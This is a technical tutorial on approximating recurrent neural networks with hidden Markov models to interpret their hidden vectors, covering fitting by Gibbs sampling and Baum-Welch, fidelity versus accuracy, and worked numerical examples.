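# Approximating recurrent neural networks with hidden Markov models to interpret their hidden states

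## Recurrent networks, hidden Markov models and the idea of a surrogate

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal vector of numbers at each step. People have used RNNs for speech recognition, translation, handwriting generation and language modelling, where the right output can depend on items that came much earlier. The vector holds whatever information the network has kept about the sequence so far. It is hard to interpret because it may have hundreds of coordinates, and nothing in training ties any one of them to a concept.

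A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a simpler sequence model than a recurrent neural network (RNN). Its memory at any moment is one state from a short list. To understand a trained RNN, an analyst can record its internal vectors, fit an HMM to them, and study the HMM's few states instead of the vectors. But one can fit an HMM to almost any sequence of vectors, so a fitted model proves little by itself. The analyst still has to decide what its states are supposed to be evidence of.

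### The recurrent network

Write $x_t$ for the item that the network reads at step $t$ and $h_t$ for its internal vector after reading it, the hidden vector. The whole family of networks obeys one rule:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $f$ is the same at every step, and training sets its parameters. In the simplest version, $f$ multiplies the previous hidden vector and the current input by two weight matrices, adds the results, and applies tanh to map each coordinate to a value between −1 and 1: $h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t)$.

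An output layer then turns the hidden vector into a prediction. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained RNNs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. Their output layer computes one score per character, $y_t = W_y h_t$, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Earlier characters affect the prediction only through the network's internal memory. If the text opened a quotation 200 characters ago, the network can predict a closing mark only if every update since has preserved some trace of the opening one.

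Plain RNNs are hard to train over such distances, because the training signal tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a common kind of RNN, eases the problem with a second internal vector, the memory vector $c_t$, and with gates that control what the network keeps, writes and reveals. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden vector:

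$$c_t = k_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $g_t$ holds the candidate new values. The gate $k_t$ is the "forget gate" (most papers call it $f$, but that letter is already used here). In coordinates where $k_t$ is near 1 and the input gate $i_t$ is near 0, the stored number passes to the next step almost unchanged. Karpathy and colleagues found several memory cells (coordinates of $c_t$) whose forget gates stayed above 0.9 nearly all the time.

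An LSTM uses both $h_t$ and $c_t$ to compute its next state, so recording only $h_t$ leaves out part of its memory. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, chose plain RNNs for their extraction work partly because the next hidden vector then depends only on the current one and the input. An LSTM has the same property if the analyst joins $h_t$ and $c_t$ into one vector, but that vector is twice as long and so harder to model.

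### The hidden Markov model

An HMM with $n$ states consists of three sets of probabilities. The initial distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. The transition matrix $T$ has an entry $T_{ij}$ for the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, so each row sums to one. (Some authors, including Krakovna (2016) in *Building Interpretable Models*, use the transpose, whose columns sum to one.) Each state also has an emission distribution over observations. For text, this is a list of character probabilities. For vector observations, it can be a multivariate normal distribution with its own mean and covariance.

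The model generates a sequence by drawing a first state, drawing an observation from that state's emission distribution, drawing the next state from the matching row of $T$, and so on. An observer sees only the observations. The defining assumption is that the future is independent of the past given the current state, so the model's only memory is which of the $n$ states it is in.

Because the state is hidden, an observer can at most assign a probability to each state given the observations so far. The forward algorithm computes this list of probabilities, called the belief vector. Suppose, for example, that a model has two states and two symbols, "a" and "b". Its initial distribution is (0.5, 0.5), the rows of $T$ are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and "a" has probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2.

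Suppose the first observation is "a". Multiply each state's prior probability by the probability that it emits "a":

- state 1: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- state 2: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

The sum, 0.55, is the probability that the model gave to "a" before seeing it. Dividing by the sum gives the belief vector (0.727, 0.273). To predict the next symbol, first pass the belief through the transition matrix. State 1 gets 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.2 = 0.709, and state 2 gets the remaining 0.291. The probability that the next symbol is "a" is then 0.709 × 0.8 + 0.291 × 0.3 = 0.655. In general, with $b_t(i)$ for the belief in state $i$,

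$$P(x_{t+1} \mid b_t) = \sum_i \sum_j b_t(i)\, T_{ij}\, P(x_{t+1} \mid j)$$

If the second symbol is "a", the same multiplication and division changes the belief to (0.867, 0.133), and the probability of a third "a" rises to 0.703. If the second symbol is "b", the belief becomes (0.411, 0.589).

The usual score for a sequence model, the predictive log-likelihood, is also computed from these probabilities. It is the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each observation just before it arrived. It is measured in nats, and values closer to zero are better. For the string "aa" it is the average of ln 0.55 and ln 0.655, about −0.51. Assigning each symbol a probability of one half would score −0.69.

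An analyst can also run a backward pass, which revises the belief at each step using later observations. This helps estimate the model, but a score for prediction has to leave it out, as Krakovna's does. Any comparison with a hidden vector must also exclude the backward pass, because the vector depends on nothing later than its own time step.

### Hidden vectors, hidden states and beliefs

Recurrent networks and hidden Markov models both have a "hidden state", and the shared term often causes confusion. Krakovna, who combined the two kinds of model, warns that the two are "not to be confused with each other", since a recurrent network's hidden state is a continuous vector with many dimensions and a hidden Markov model's is a categorical variable. They also differ in where randomness enters.

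After training, the hidden vector is a deterministic function of the inputs, so a network given the same text and starting vector always produces the same hidden vectors. When an RNN generates text, randomness comes from sampling each character from the softmax probabilities, and the sampled characters then fully determine the hidden vector.

The state of an HMM is random even when the observations are known. In the example above, four paths through the states could have produced "aa". The path that stays in state 1 accounts for 80% of the probability, the path that stays in state 2 for 10%, and the two that switch states together for the remaining 10%.

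But the HMM does have a deterministic memory, the belief vector. The forward algorithm computes $b_t$ from $b_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ alone, and the RNN update has the same form. The belief vector is therefore the natural counterpart of the RNN's hidden vector.

| | Hidden vector of an RNN | State of an HMM | Belief vector of an HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values | real numbers, one per coordinate | one of $n$ labels | $n$ probabilities that sum to one |
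| Given the observations so far | fixed | usually still uncertain | fixed |
| How it changes | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ | random draw from a row of $T$ | forward algorithm |

Analysts often reduce the belief vector to its most probable state and colour the text by that state. The result is easy to read but loses information, because a two-state HMM can have many more than two distinct belief vectors. In the example, state 1 is the most probable state after both "a" and "aa", but the model's probability of another "a" is 0.655 after "a" and 0.703 after "aa".

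*Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006), a thesis that includes a survey of the field, explains why a random model can describe a deterministic network. Suppose an analyst puts two nearby hidden vectors into one group, A. On the same input, the network moves from one of them to a vector in group B and from the other to a vector in group C. Both moves are determined, but someone who knows only that the network was in group A cannot tell which will happen and has to assign probabilities.

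An HMM's transitions also appear random because its transition matrix does not depend on which symbol the network reads next, so it averages over the possible symbols. A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) has a finite set of states and assigns probabilities to transitions labelled with symbols, which separates this effect from the effect of grouping. In either model, a transition probability of 0.7 is not evidence that the network itself behaves randomly.

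### What one can claim for a surrogate

A surrogate is a simpler model that an analyst fits to a trained network to explain it. The trained network is the source network, and the simpler model's discrete states are surrogate states. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) describe the general idea as extracting a more interpretable discrete model from a black-box RNN to capture its behaviour. Jacobsson asks for models that mimic the network and are easier to understand, but these two demands conflict once the network does anything complicated.

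Saying that a surrogate captures a network's behaviour can mean that it predicts the data, that it matches the network's outputs, that its states match the network's internal organisation, or that the network uses those states. These claims need different evidence, and papers do not always distinguish them.

Predictive log-likelihood on fresh text is a good measure of how well a surrogate predicts the data. But an HMM trained without any use of an RNN can also score respectably, so a good score shows that the surrogate is a usable sequence model without showing whether it resembles the network.

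Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the network's outputs. Jacobsson distinguishes it from accuracy on the data and notes that the two differ when the network is bad at its task, because a faithful surrogate must reproduce the network's errors. Suppose the two-state HMM above generated the data, and a poorly trained network gives the next "a" a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.655. A surrogate that gives 0.655 will have an average log-likelihood of −0.64 nats at that step, against −0.86 for the network. The surrogate predicts the data better than the network does, but it is a worse account of the network because it doesn't reproduce the network's error.

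Something close to this has happened in practice. Giles and colleagues reported in 1992 that automata extracted from RNNs sometimes generalised better than the RNNs themselves. This is useful for finding the grammar behind the data, but when the aim is to explain the network, each improvement is a point where the surrogate differs from it. Jacobsson found no study up to 2006 that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy, and most of the networks in that literature performed so well that the difference was hardly visible.

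Even perfect fidelity shows only that a surrogate reproduces the network's outputs. Jacobsson describes a method by Vahed and Omlin that builds an automaton from recorded inputs and outputs alone, and that recovered the correct automaton more often than methods that cluster the hidden vectors. Because the method does not use the hidden vectors, its success cannot support any claim about the network's internal organisation.

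There is also not always a single organisation to find. Automata with different numbers of states can accept exactly the same strings, and the automata that analysts extract from networks usually have redundant states at first. Jacobsson also recounts a case from 1991 in which a network had learned its task, but its hidden vectors formed no clusters that corresponded directly to the states of the machine behind the training strings. The network had apparently found a different correct solution.

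According to Ginn and colleagues' summary, Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN that robustly learns a regular language (one that some finite automaton can recognise) must organise its hidden vectors in correspondence with that automaton. This condition is demanding, and the theorem does not guarantee the same correspondence in a network trained on novels or source code.

An even stronger claim is that the network uses the states. Karpathy and colleagues found a memory cell that starts high after each line break and declines with every character until the next, like a counter of line length. They also found that their LSTM predicts the line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters, distinctly better than a model that sees only the previous 20 characters. These findings are consistent with the network using the cell to predict line breaks, but both would also hold if the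 output layer took its count from other coordinates and did not use this one.

The same doubt applies to a surrogate state. Hidden vectors can form distinct groups that have no effect on the output. Jacobsson notes that, in neural networks generally, the output layer may map neighbouring vectors to different outputs and distant vectors to similar ones. To show that a network uses a state, an analyst has to intervene on the hidden vector and check that the network's predictions change as the surrogate implies.

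### From finite-state machines to hidden Markov models

The search for discrete states inside RNNs began with cluster analysis. In 1989 Cleeremans and colleagues trained a network on strings from a small finite-state machine, and the clusters of its hidden vectors appeared to correspond to the machine's states. In 1990 Elman clustered the hidden vectors of a network trained to predict words and found that they grouped by word class and meaning. He remarked that clustering loses the order in which the network moves between these groups.

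Giles and colleagues supplied the missing transitions in 1991 and 1992. They divided the hidden space into boxes by cutting each coordinate into equal intervals. Starting from the network's initial vector, they fed in every possible symbol, noted which box the network reached, and repeated the search from each new box until no more appeared. The boxes became the states of a deterministic automaton, which they then reduced to its smallest equivalent. Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that this kind of extraction can return illusory finite-state descriptions. Ginn and colleagues still cluster hidden vectors to build finite-state machines, now for real data such as word inflection in 24 languages. They want an accurate machine more than an explanation, so they also alter the network's training to encourage it to behave like a finite automaton.

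Researchers began adding probabilities to extracted machines in the late 1990s. When a network is recorded running on data, the same group of hidden vectors will lead to different successors on the same symbol, which a deterministic automaton cannot represent. In *Extracting stochastic machines from recurrent neural networks trained on complex symbolic sequences* (1998), Tino and Vojtek studied networks trained on a single long, unpredictable sequence and used the frequencies of the different successors as transition probabilities. Jacobsson objects that the extracted machines did not model the network's output, which makes their fidelity hard to judge.

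In *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) proposed using HMMs. They started from the LSTM cells that Karpathy and colleagues (2015) had visualised by colouring each character of a text according to a cell's value. Some cells switched on inside quotation marks, others inside comments or bracketed conditions, and one kept track of a quotation for some 230 characters although training had passed gradients back over only 100. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez credit that work with showing that a person can interpret about 10% of the memory dimensions by eye. Karpathy and colleagues give examples but no percentage, so the figure is best treated as rough.

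Any such figure leaves most of the memory unexamined, and inspecting one coordinate at a time misses whatever the network stores across several. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez wanted "the big picture of the state changes". They extracted the hidden vectors of a trained LSTM and approximated them with an HMM. Because they left the network unchanged, their HMM is a post-hoc surrogate. They contrast this with earlier work by Che and colleagues, who used decision trees to imitate an LSTM's output probabilities and treated everything inside it as a black box. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also built hybrid models, which contain both an HMM and an RNN and use them to make predictions.

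## Fitting a hidden Markov model to recorded hidden vectors

To fit a post-hoc surrogate, the analyst runs the source network over a long text and treats the recorded hidden vectors as observations from an HMM. Each HMM state then stands for a region of the hidden space, and the transition matrix describes how the network moves between regions. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez did this with LSTMs that predict text one character at a time, and Krakovna's dissertation has more detail.

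### Recording and inspecting the vectors

The hidden vectors should be recorded on text that the network was not trained on, because it may have memorised passages of its training text, and states fitted to those passages may not appear elsewhere. A separate stretch of unseen text should be held out to score the surrogate. Krakovna reports scores on both training and validation text and estimates part of the surrogate from training text, so the fit probably used text that the LSTM had already seen.

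The character just read, the hidden vector, the network's output probabilities and the next character are worth saving at each step, as is the memory vector if the network is an LSTM. In a network with several layers, each layer has its own hidden vector, so the analyst has to choose among them or join them. Krakovna took the vectors from a two-layer LSTM but does not specify which layer or whether they included the memory vector. In the experiment on the Penn Treebank (a collection of newspaper text), the vectors apparently had 100 dimensions.

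The vectors must stay in order, because the HMM learns its transitions from consecutive pairs. If computer memory is limited, the analyst should keep unbroken stretches of text rather than a random sample of steps. If the network resets its hidden vector at the start of each document, the analyst should treat each document as a separate sequence. Joining the documents would add transitions from the end of one to the start of the next, which the network never made. The Python library hmmlearn accepts a list of sequence lengths to mark where each document ends, as its *Tutorial* explains.

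The next step is to examine the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. A plot of the first few components shows whether the vectors form separate clumps or one continuous cloud. If they form a cloud, an HMM will still divide it into states, but the borders between the states won't correspond to gaps in the data.

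Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also used PCA to set the number of states, choosing 20 because the first 20 components captured almost all the variance. This is a weak reason, since the number of components depends on how many directions the vectors vary in, while each state represents a cluster. Ten tight clusters along a straight line need only one component, but a single round cloud can need 20. Scores on held-out text are a better guide for choosing the number of states.

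A third use of PCA is to shorten the vectors before fitting. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) fitted an HMM to the weights of classifiers trained on successive periods of data, keeping only the leading components and rescaling each to unit variance. The same preparation works for hidden vectors, but PCA ranks directions by variance, so it may drop a direction in which the vectors vary little but to which the output layer gives large weights. To check for this, the analyst can rebuild each hidden vector from the remaining components, pass it through the output layer, and compare the resulting predictions with the original ones. If they differ much, the shortened vectors have lost information that the network uses.

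### From clusters to a Gaussian HMM

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez started the fit from k-means clusters because it converges faster that way than from random states. K-means places $k$ centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each vector's cluster is then the provisional state for its time step.

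K-means ignores time, so it would return the same clusters if someone shuffled the recording. The HMM adds the order of the steps. Each state has one multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution over hidden vectors, a standard choice that *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) also makes for conversations. With $s_t$ for the surrogate state at step $t$,

$$h_t \mid s_t = i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

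The mean $\mu_i$ is the centre of the state's region, and the covariance $\Sigma_i$ gives the region's size and shape.

According to *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a review of methods for brain recordings, HMMs make fewer spurious switches between states than clustering does. Suppose one vector has a density of 0.6 under state 2 and 0.4 under state 1, and the vectors just before and after it clearly belong to state 1. K-means would probably put the middle vector in cluster 2. An HMM with the transition rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) scores whole paths, giving 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324 for the path 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012 for the path 1, 2, 1. The middle step therefore belongs to state 1 with probability 0.96.

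This benefit shrinks as the vectors gain dimensions. For example, suppose two states have unit variances and means that differ by one standard deviation in each of 100 independent coordinates. For a vector at the first mean, the two log densities differ by 50 nats, while a transition with probability 0.01 lowers the log probability by only 4.6 nats. The Gaussian densities then determine almost every assignment, and fitting the HMM is much like clustering the vectors first and counting transitions afterwards.

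A more basic problem with the Gaussian model is that it treats successive hidden vectors as independent given the states, whereas the network computes each vector from the previous one. For example, Karpathy and colleagues found a memory cell whose value declines steadily from one line break to the next. A Gaussian HMM can represent this decline only as a chain of states such as "early in the line" and "late in the line", although the network has no border between them.

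### The sampling loop

The states and parameters are both unknown at the start, but each is easy to estimate given the other. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez therefore used Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing a state for every time step given the current parameters and drawing new parameters given those states. Their algorithm listing draws the states first in each round, but k-means supplies only states, so the first round needs parameters computed from the clusters.

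**Drawing the states.** The method is forward filtering, backward sampling. The forward pass is the forward algorithm of the previous section, with a Gaussian density where the character probability used to be:

$$b_t(j) \propto \mathcal{N}(h_t \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j) \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the values still need dividing by their sum. At the last step, the sampler draws a state from the belief vector. It then works backwards, drawing each earlier state given the one it has just drawn:

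$$P(s_t = i \mid s_{t+1} = j,\ h_1, \dots, h_t) \propto b_t(i)\, T_{ij}$$

This formula uses no vectors after step $t$ because, once the next state is known, they add no information about the current state. *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a full derivation and warns that drawing each state separately from its own belief vector is a different procedure.

The two-state character model from the previous section shows the size of the difference. For the string "aa", its belief vectors were (0.727, 0.273) and (0.867, 0.133). Drawing each state separately from these vectors would produce a path that switches states a third of the time. Backward sampling draws the second state first. If that is state 1, the weights for the first state are 0.727 × 0.9 and 0.273 × 0.2, so state 1 has probability 0.92. If it is state 2, state 1 has probability only 0.25. The resulting paths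 switch 10% of the time, the correct figure. Separate draws would exaggerate the number of switches, and the next step of the loop depends on the transition counts.

**Drawing the transition rows.** Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times the sampled path moves from state $i$ to state $j$. The prior for each row of $T$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. With parameter $\alpha$ for every entry, the updated distribution is again a Dirichlet:

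$$(T_{i1}, \dots, T_{in}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha + n_{i1}, \dots, \alpha + n_{in})$$

The parameter $\alpha$ works like $\alpha$ imaginary transitions of each kind, counted before any data are seen. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez do not report the value they used. A common choice is $\alpha = 1$, which both *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (2022) and *Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) use.

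Take a recording of ten steps and suppose that the sampled path is 1112221122. It has nine transitions:

| | to state 1 | to state 2 | Dirichlet with $\alpha = 1$ | Mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 3 | 2 | (4, 3) | (4/7, 3/7) |
| from state 2 | 1 | 3 | (2, 4) | (1/3, 2/3) |

Without the prior, the rows would be (0.6, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.75). The sampler draws each row at random from its Dirichlet distribution instead of using the mean. With so few transitions, the draws vary widely, and the first entry of row 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.17. With a thousand times as many transitions in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 0.007, and the prior would have little effect.

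**Drawing the means and covariances.** The usual prior for a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance is the Normal-Inverse-Wishart distribution. The lecture notes *The Multivariate Normal Distribution* define it in two parts:

$$\Sigma_i \sim \text{IW}(\nu_0, \Psi_0), \qquad \mu_i \mid \Sigma_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_0, \Sigma_i / \kappa_0)$$

IW is the inverse Wishart, a distribution over covariance matrices. The prior mean is $\mu_0$, and $\kappa_0$ is the number of imaginary observations behind it. The matrix $\Psi_0$ acts as a prior sum of squared deviations, and $\nu_0$ sets how firmly the prior holds to it. If the sampled path puts $m$ vectors in state $i$, with average $\bar h$ and sum of squared deviations $S$ (a matrix), the four numbers become

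$$\kappa_m = \kappa_0 + m, \qquad \nu_m = \nu_0 + m, \qquad \mu_m = \frac{\kappa_0 \mu_0 + m \bar h}{\kappa_0 + m}$$

$$\Psi_m = \Psi_0 + S + \frac{\kappa_0 m}{\kappa_0 + m} (\bar h - \mu_0)(\bar h - \mu_0)^\top$$

The sampler draws a covariance from $\text{IW}(\nu_m, \Psi_m)$ and then a mean from $\mathcal{N}(\mu_m, \Sigma_i / \kappa_m)$.

The formula of Krakovna and Doshi-Velez has a prior mean of zero and, in effect, $\kappa_0 = 1$, which can distort the estimates for states with few vectors. Suppose the hidden vector has a single coordinate and the five steps in state 1 have values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. Their average is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.06. With $\nu_0 = 3$ and $\Psi_0 = 0.02$, the expected mean falls to 0.67, and the expected variance rises to 0.096, a standard deviation of 0.31. Nearly all of the increase comes from the last term of $\Psi_m$, which grows with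 the distance between 0.8 and the prior mean of zero. With 5,000 vectors of the same average and spread, the mean would be 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.064. Centring the recording first, or setting $\mu_0$ to its overall average, makes the prior less arbitrary.

Longer vectors need a stronger prior, because $\nu_0$ must exceed the number of dimensions minus one. For 100-dimensional vectors, the covariance prior therefore has the weight of about 100 observations, and it can outweigh the data for a state that the network visits only 50 times.

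Early rounds of sampling still reflect the starting point, so analysts discard them. *Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* runs its sampler for 500 rounds and drops the first 100.

### Baum-Welch, the common alternative

Most software fits HMMs by expectation-maximisation, known for HMMs as the Baum-Welch algorithm. It also alternates between states and parameters, but it draws nothing at random. Linderman (2025), in *Hidden Markov Models*, sets out the steps. A forward and a backward pass compute $\gamma_t(i)$, the probability of state $i$ at step $t$ given the whole recording, and $\xi_t(i,j)$, the probability of state $i$ at step $t$ followed by state $j$. The new parameters are then weighted averages:

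$$T_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \xi_t(i,j)}{\sum_t \sum_k \xi_t(i,k)}, \qquad \mu_i = \frac{\sum_t \gamma_t(i)\, h_t}{\sum_t \gamma_t(i)}, \qquad \Sigma_i = \frac{\sum_t \gamma_t(i)(h_t - \mu_i)(h_t - \mu_i)^\top}{\sum_t \gamma_t(i)}$$

For the string "aa", the sampler would draw one path and count one transition. Baum-Welch divides that count among the four possible paths in proportion to their probabilities.

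| | Sampling loop | Baum-Welch |
|---|---|---|
| States | one random path per round | probabilities for every state at every step |
| Transition rows | drawn from a Dirichlet | expected counts, divided by their sum |
| Gaussians | drawn from a Normal-Inverse-Wishart | weighted means and covariances |
| Likelihood of the recording | rises and falls | never falls from one round to the next |
| Result | many sets of parameters | one set |

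Both methods multiply long chains of probabilities, and the products soon fall outside the range that computer arithmetic can represent. Linderman avoids this by rescaling the forward values to sum to one at every step, as in the worked example of the previous section.

With a million recorded vectors, the sampler's draws vary very little except for the rarest states, and Baum-Welch is the simpler choice. The sampler is more useful when some states are rare, because the prior keeps their estimates reasonable and the draws show how uncertain those estimates are. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez give no reason for preferring the sampler. In their later workshop paper, they use it only for an HMM trained directly on the data, and they no longer use the Gaussian surrogate.

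### From Gaussian states to predictions of characters

The fitted model assigns densities to hidden vectors but no probabilities to text. To score it against a character-level network, the analyst needs an emission matrix, which gives the probability of each character in each state. Krakovna built one from "the training outputs" after fitting the Gaussians, but did not give the counting rule.

There are two sensible rules for pairing states with characters. The first pairs each state with the character that the network has just read. The prediction formula from the previous section then applies unchanged, with $T$ moving the belief vector forward before the table is used to find the character probabilities of the next state. The second rule pairs each state with the character that comes next, so the table gives the prediction directly, without using $T$ in that last step.

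Suppose the ten steps of the toy path 1112221122 came from the text "aabbbaaabb". Under the first rule, "a" accounts for 4 of the 5 characters in state 1 and 1 of the 5 in state 2. The recording ends in state 2, whose transition row is (1/3, 2/3), so the probability that "a" comes next is 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.40. Under the second rule, the prediction is 0.50, because "a" is the next character after two of the four state 2 steps that have a successor. The two predictions will usually be closer with real data, but they need not agree.

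If the emission matrix already gives the next character, applying $T$ first mistakenly predicts two characters ahead. Krakovna's dissertation uses "output" for the next character when describing the text data but also applies $T$ before the emission matrix, so it is unclear whether the definition and the prediction step are consistent.

A third table is better for explaining the network. The analyst averages the network's own output probabilities over all the steps in a state, instead of using the characters that actually followed. The surrogate is then built for fidelity to the network rather than accuracy on the data.

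The Gaussian fit doesn't take into account how well the states predict the next character. It groups hidden vectors by where they are dense, and two vectors in the same region may lead to very different next characters. Krakovna found that the hidden Markov model's predictive log-likelihood fell as fitting went on, and suspected that the model was overfitting to the vectors and so predicting the characters less well.

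### Reading the network or running alone

At test time, an analyst can use the same surrogate in two ways. In the first, the source network runs over the new text and the surrogate receives its hidden vectors. The belief vector comes from the Gaussian densities, as it did during fitting. In the second, the surrogate runs alone and receives only characters. The emission matrix then takes the place of the Gaussians:

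$$b_t(j) \propto E_j(x_t) \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}$$

Here $E_j(x_t)$ is the probability, in state $j$, of the character just read, so this version needs a table made by the first counting rule.

The difference matters most for long memories. For example, a surrogate might have one state for text inside quotation marks and one for text outside. At each character it stays in its current state with probability 0.98, and each ordinary letter is equally likely in both states. Suppose the network has read an opening mark and then 50 letters. If its hidden vectors still differ clearly between the two situations, a surrogate that reads them will give "inside" a probability close to 1. A surrogate that runs alone also starts with a probability close to 1, but because the letters don't distinguish the two states, that probability drifts towards one half and is 0.56 after 50 letters.

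A good score in the first use shows that the surrogate states preserve useful information from the hidden vector, but not that the surrogate's transitions can reproduce the network's behaviour, because the network supplies the memory at every step. A good score in the second use does show this, because the surrogate has to supply the memory itself. Reporting both scores takes little extra work, and the gap between them indicates how much the transition matrix fails to capture.

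Krakovna and Doshi-Velez compute their scores from a forward pass over the validation set that gives a state distribution at each step, but they do not make clear whether the Gaussian surrogate receives hidden vectors or characters in that pass. Krakovna introduces the emission matrix only for computing the predictive likelihood, which suggests that the surrogate received hidden vectors. If so, the result counts more strongly against the surrogate, because it predicted characters worse than an HMM trained on the text alone despite having access to the LSTM's memory.

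### Letting the input drive the transitions

An ordinary HMM generates a sequence by itself, drawing each state and then its character, whereas an RNN receives each character from outside and then updates its hidden vector. The HMM's single transition matrix averages over the possible characters, so in the quotation example it can represent that quotations end after about 50 characters, but not that a closing mark ends them.

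An input-output HMM repairs this by making the transition probabilities depend on the input. Bengio and Frasconi, in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, gave each state a small neural network that takes the current input and returns probabilities for the next state. In the vocabulary of *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models*, an ordinary HMM is homogeneous, with one constant matrix, while the input-output version has a matrix $A_t$ that can change at every step. When the inputs come from a finite alphabet, the small networks can be plain lookup tables, which amounts to one transition matrix per character:

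$$P(s_t = j \mid s_{t-1} = i,\ x_t = x) = T^{(x)}_{ij}$$

In the quotation example, the matrix for every letter leaves the state unchanged, and the matrix for the quotation mark switches it. A surrogate running alone on the text can therefore track whether the text is inside a quotation across any number of letters.

Fitting such a surrogate to hidden vectors needs only a small change to the sampling loop. At each step, the forward and backward passes use the transition matrix for that step's character, and the analyst counts transitions separately for each character. In the toy recording, state 1 has five outgoing transitions. Two occur on "a", and both return to state 1. Three occur on "b", of which one returns to state 1 and two leave it. With $\alpha = 1$, the average row (4/7, 3/7) separates into (3/4, 1/4) on "a" and (2/5, 3/5) on "b". Because this model assigns no probabilities to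 its inputs, the analyst has to predict the next character from a table made by the second or third rule above.

Bengio and Frasconi tested whether their model could decide which binary strings belonged to each of seven small artificial languages. In most of the successful runs, the transition probabilities went to 0 or 1, so the model became an ordinary finite automaton whose transition rules are easy to read. This supports the idea that much of the apparent randomness in a homogeneous HMM comes from leaving out the input. But these models learned from labelled strings and were not built to approximate a trained network.

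With 20 states, an ordinary HMM has 380 free transition probabilities, while one with a separate transition matrix for each of 65 characters has 24,700. Many combinations of character and state will hardly ever occur, so the prior will determine their rows. Grouping characters into classes such as letters, digits and punctuation reduces the number of parameters, but it imposes the analyst's categories on the network.

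Another option is to let the emissions depend on the input. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* mentions a Gaussian linear HMM, in which the observed vector also depends on an outside variable. For an RNN, that variable would be the character just read. This would help when the clusters only group hidden vectors by their latest character, because the states would then describe the variation left after removing that character's immediate effect.

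### Where the fit goes wrong

A full covariance matrix for $d$ dimensions contains $d(d+1)/2$ separate numbers. For 20 states and 100 dimensions, the four kinds of covariance that hmmlearn offers differ enormously in size:

| Covariance | What it assumes | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | every state is round, with its own width | 20 |
| diagonal | coordinates are uncorrelated within a state | 2,000 |
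| tied | all states share one shape | 5,050 |
| full | every state has its own shape | 101,000 |

If a state with a full covariance contains no more vectors than there are dimensions, those vectors lie in a flat region with zero volume, and Baum-Welch can raise the likelihood without limit by shrinking the state onto that region. The inverse Wishart prior prevents this collapse. Simpler covariances also prevent it, but each has a drawback. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* uses a tied covariance because its conversations are short. Guan used diagonal covariances after PCA, but PCA removes correlations only across the whole recording, so the components may still be strongly correlated within one state. The model may then use several states to cover one elongated cluster.

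Parameter counts in published comparisons need checking because they may omit the Gaussian means and covariances. Krakovna lists 1,000 parameters for the 20-state HMM fitted to hidden vectors on the Penn Treebank, the same as for a 20-state HMM trained on characters. That number covers only the emission matrix of an HMM with 20 states and 50 characters. The Normal-Inverse-Wishart prior implies full covariance matrices, so if the hidden vectors had 100 dimensions, the means and covariances would add another 103,000 parameters.

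The next problem is that Baum-Welch can converge to a poor local optimum of the likelihood, and the sampler can stay near one for a very long time. Bengio and Frasconi ran 20 trials with different starting weights on each of seven languages. On two of them, only 10% of the trials learned to classify all the training strings, although those that did also classified every test string correctly. An analyst who tried only one start on either of those two languages would probably have concluded that the model could not do the task.

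The remedy for local optima is to fit the model many times from different starting points. An hmmlearn example uses ten random seeds for each number of states, fitting each model on the first half of the data and scoring it on the second. Guan also used many starts and kept the solution with the highest likelihood. Repeated fits are still needed with a k-means start, because k-means has local optima too. Starting every fit from the same clusters will pull the fits towards the same answer, which can make the states look more stable than they are. It is safer to vary the k-means seed and include some random starts.

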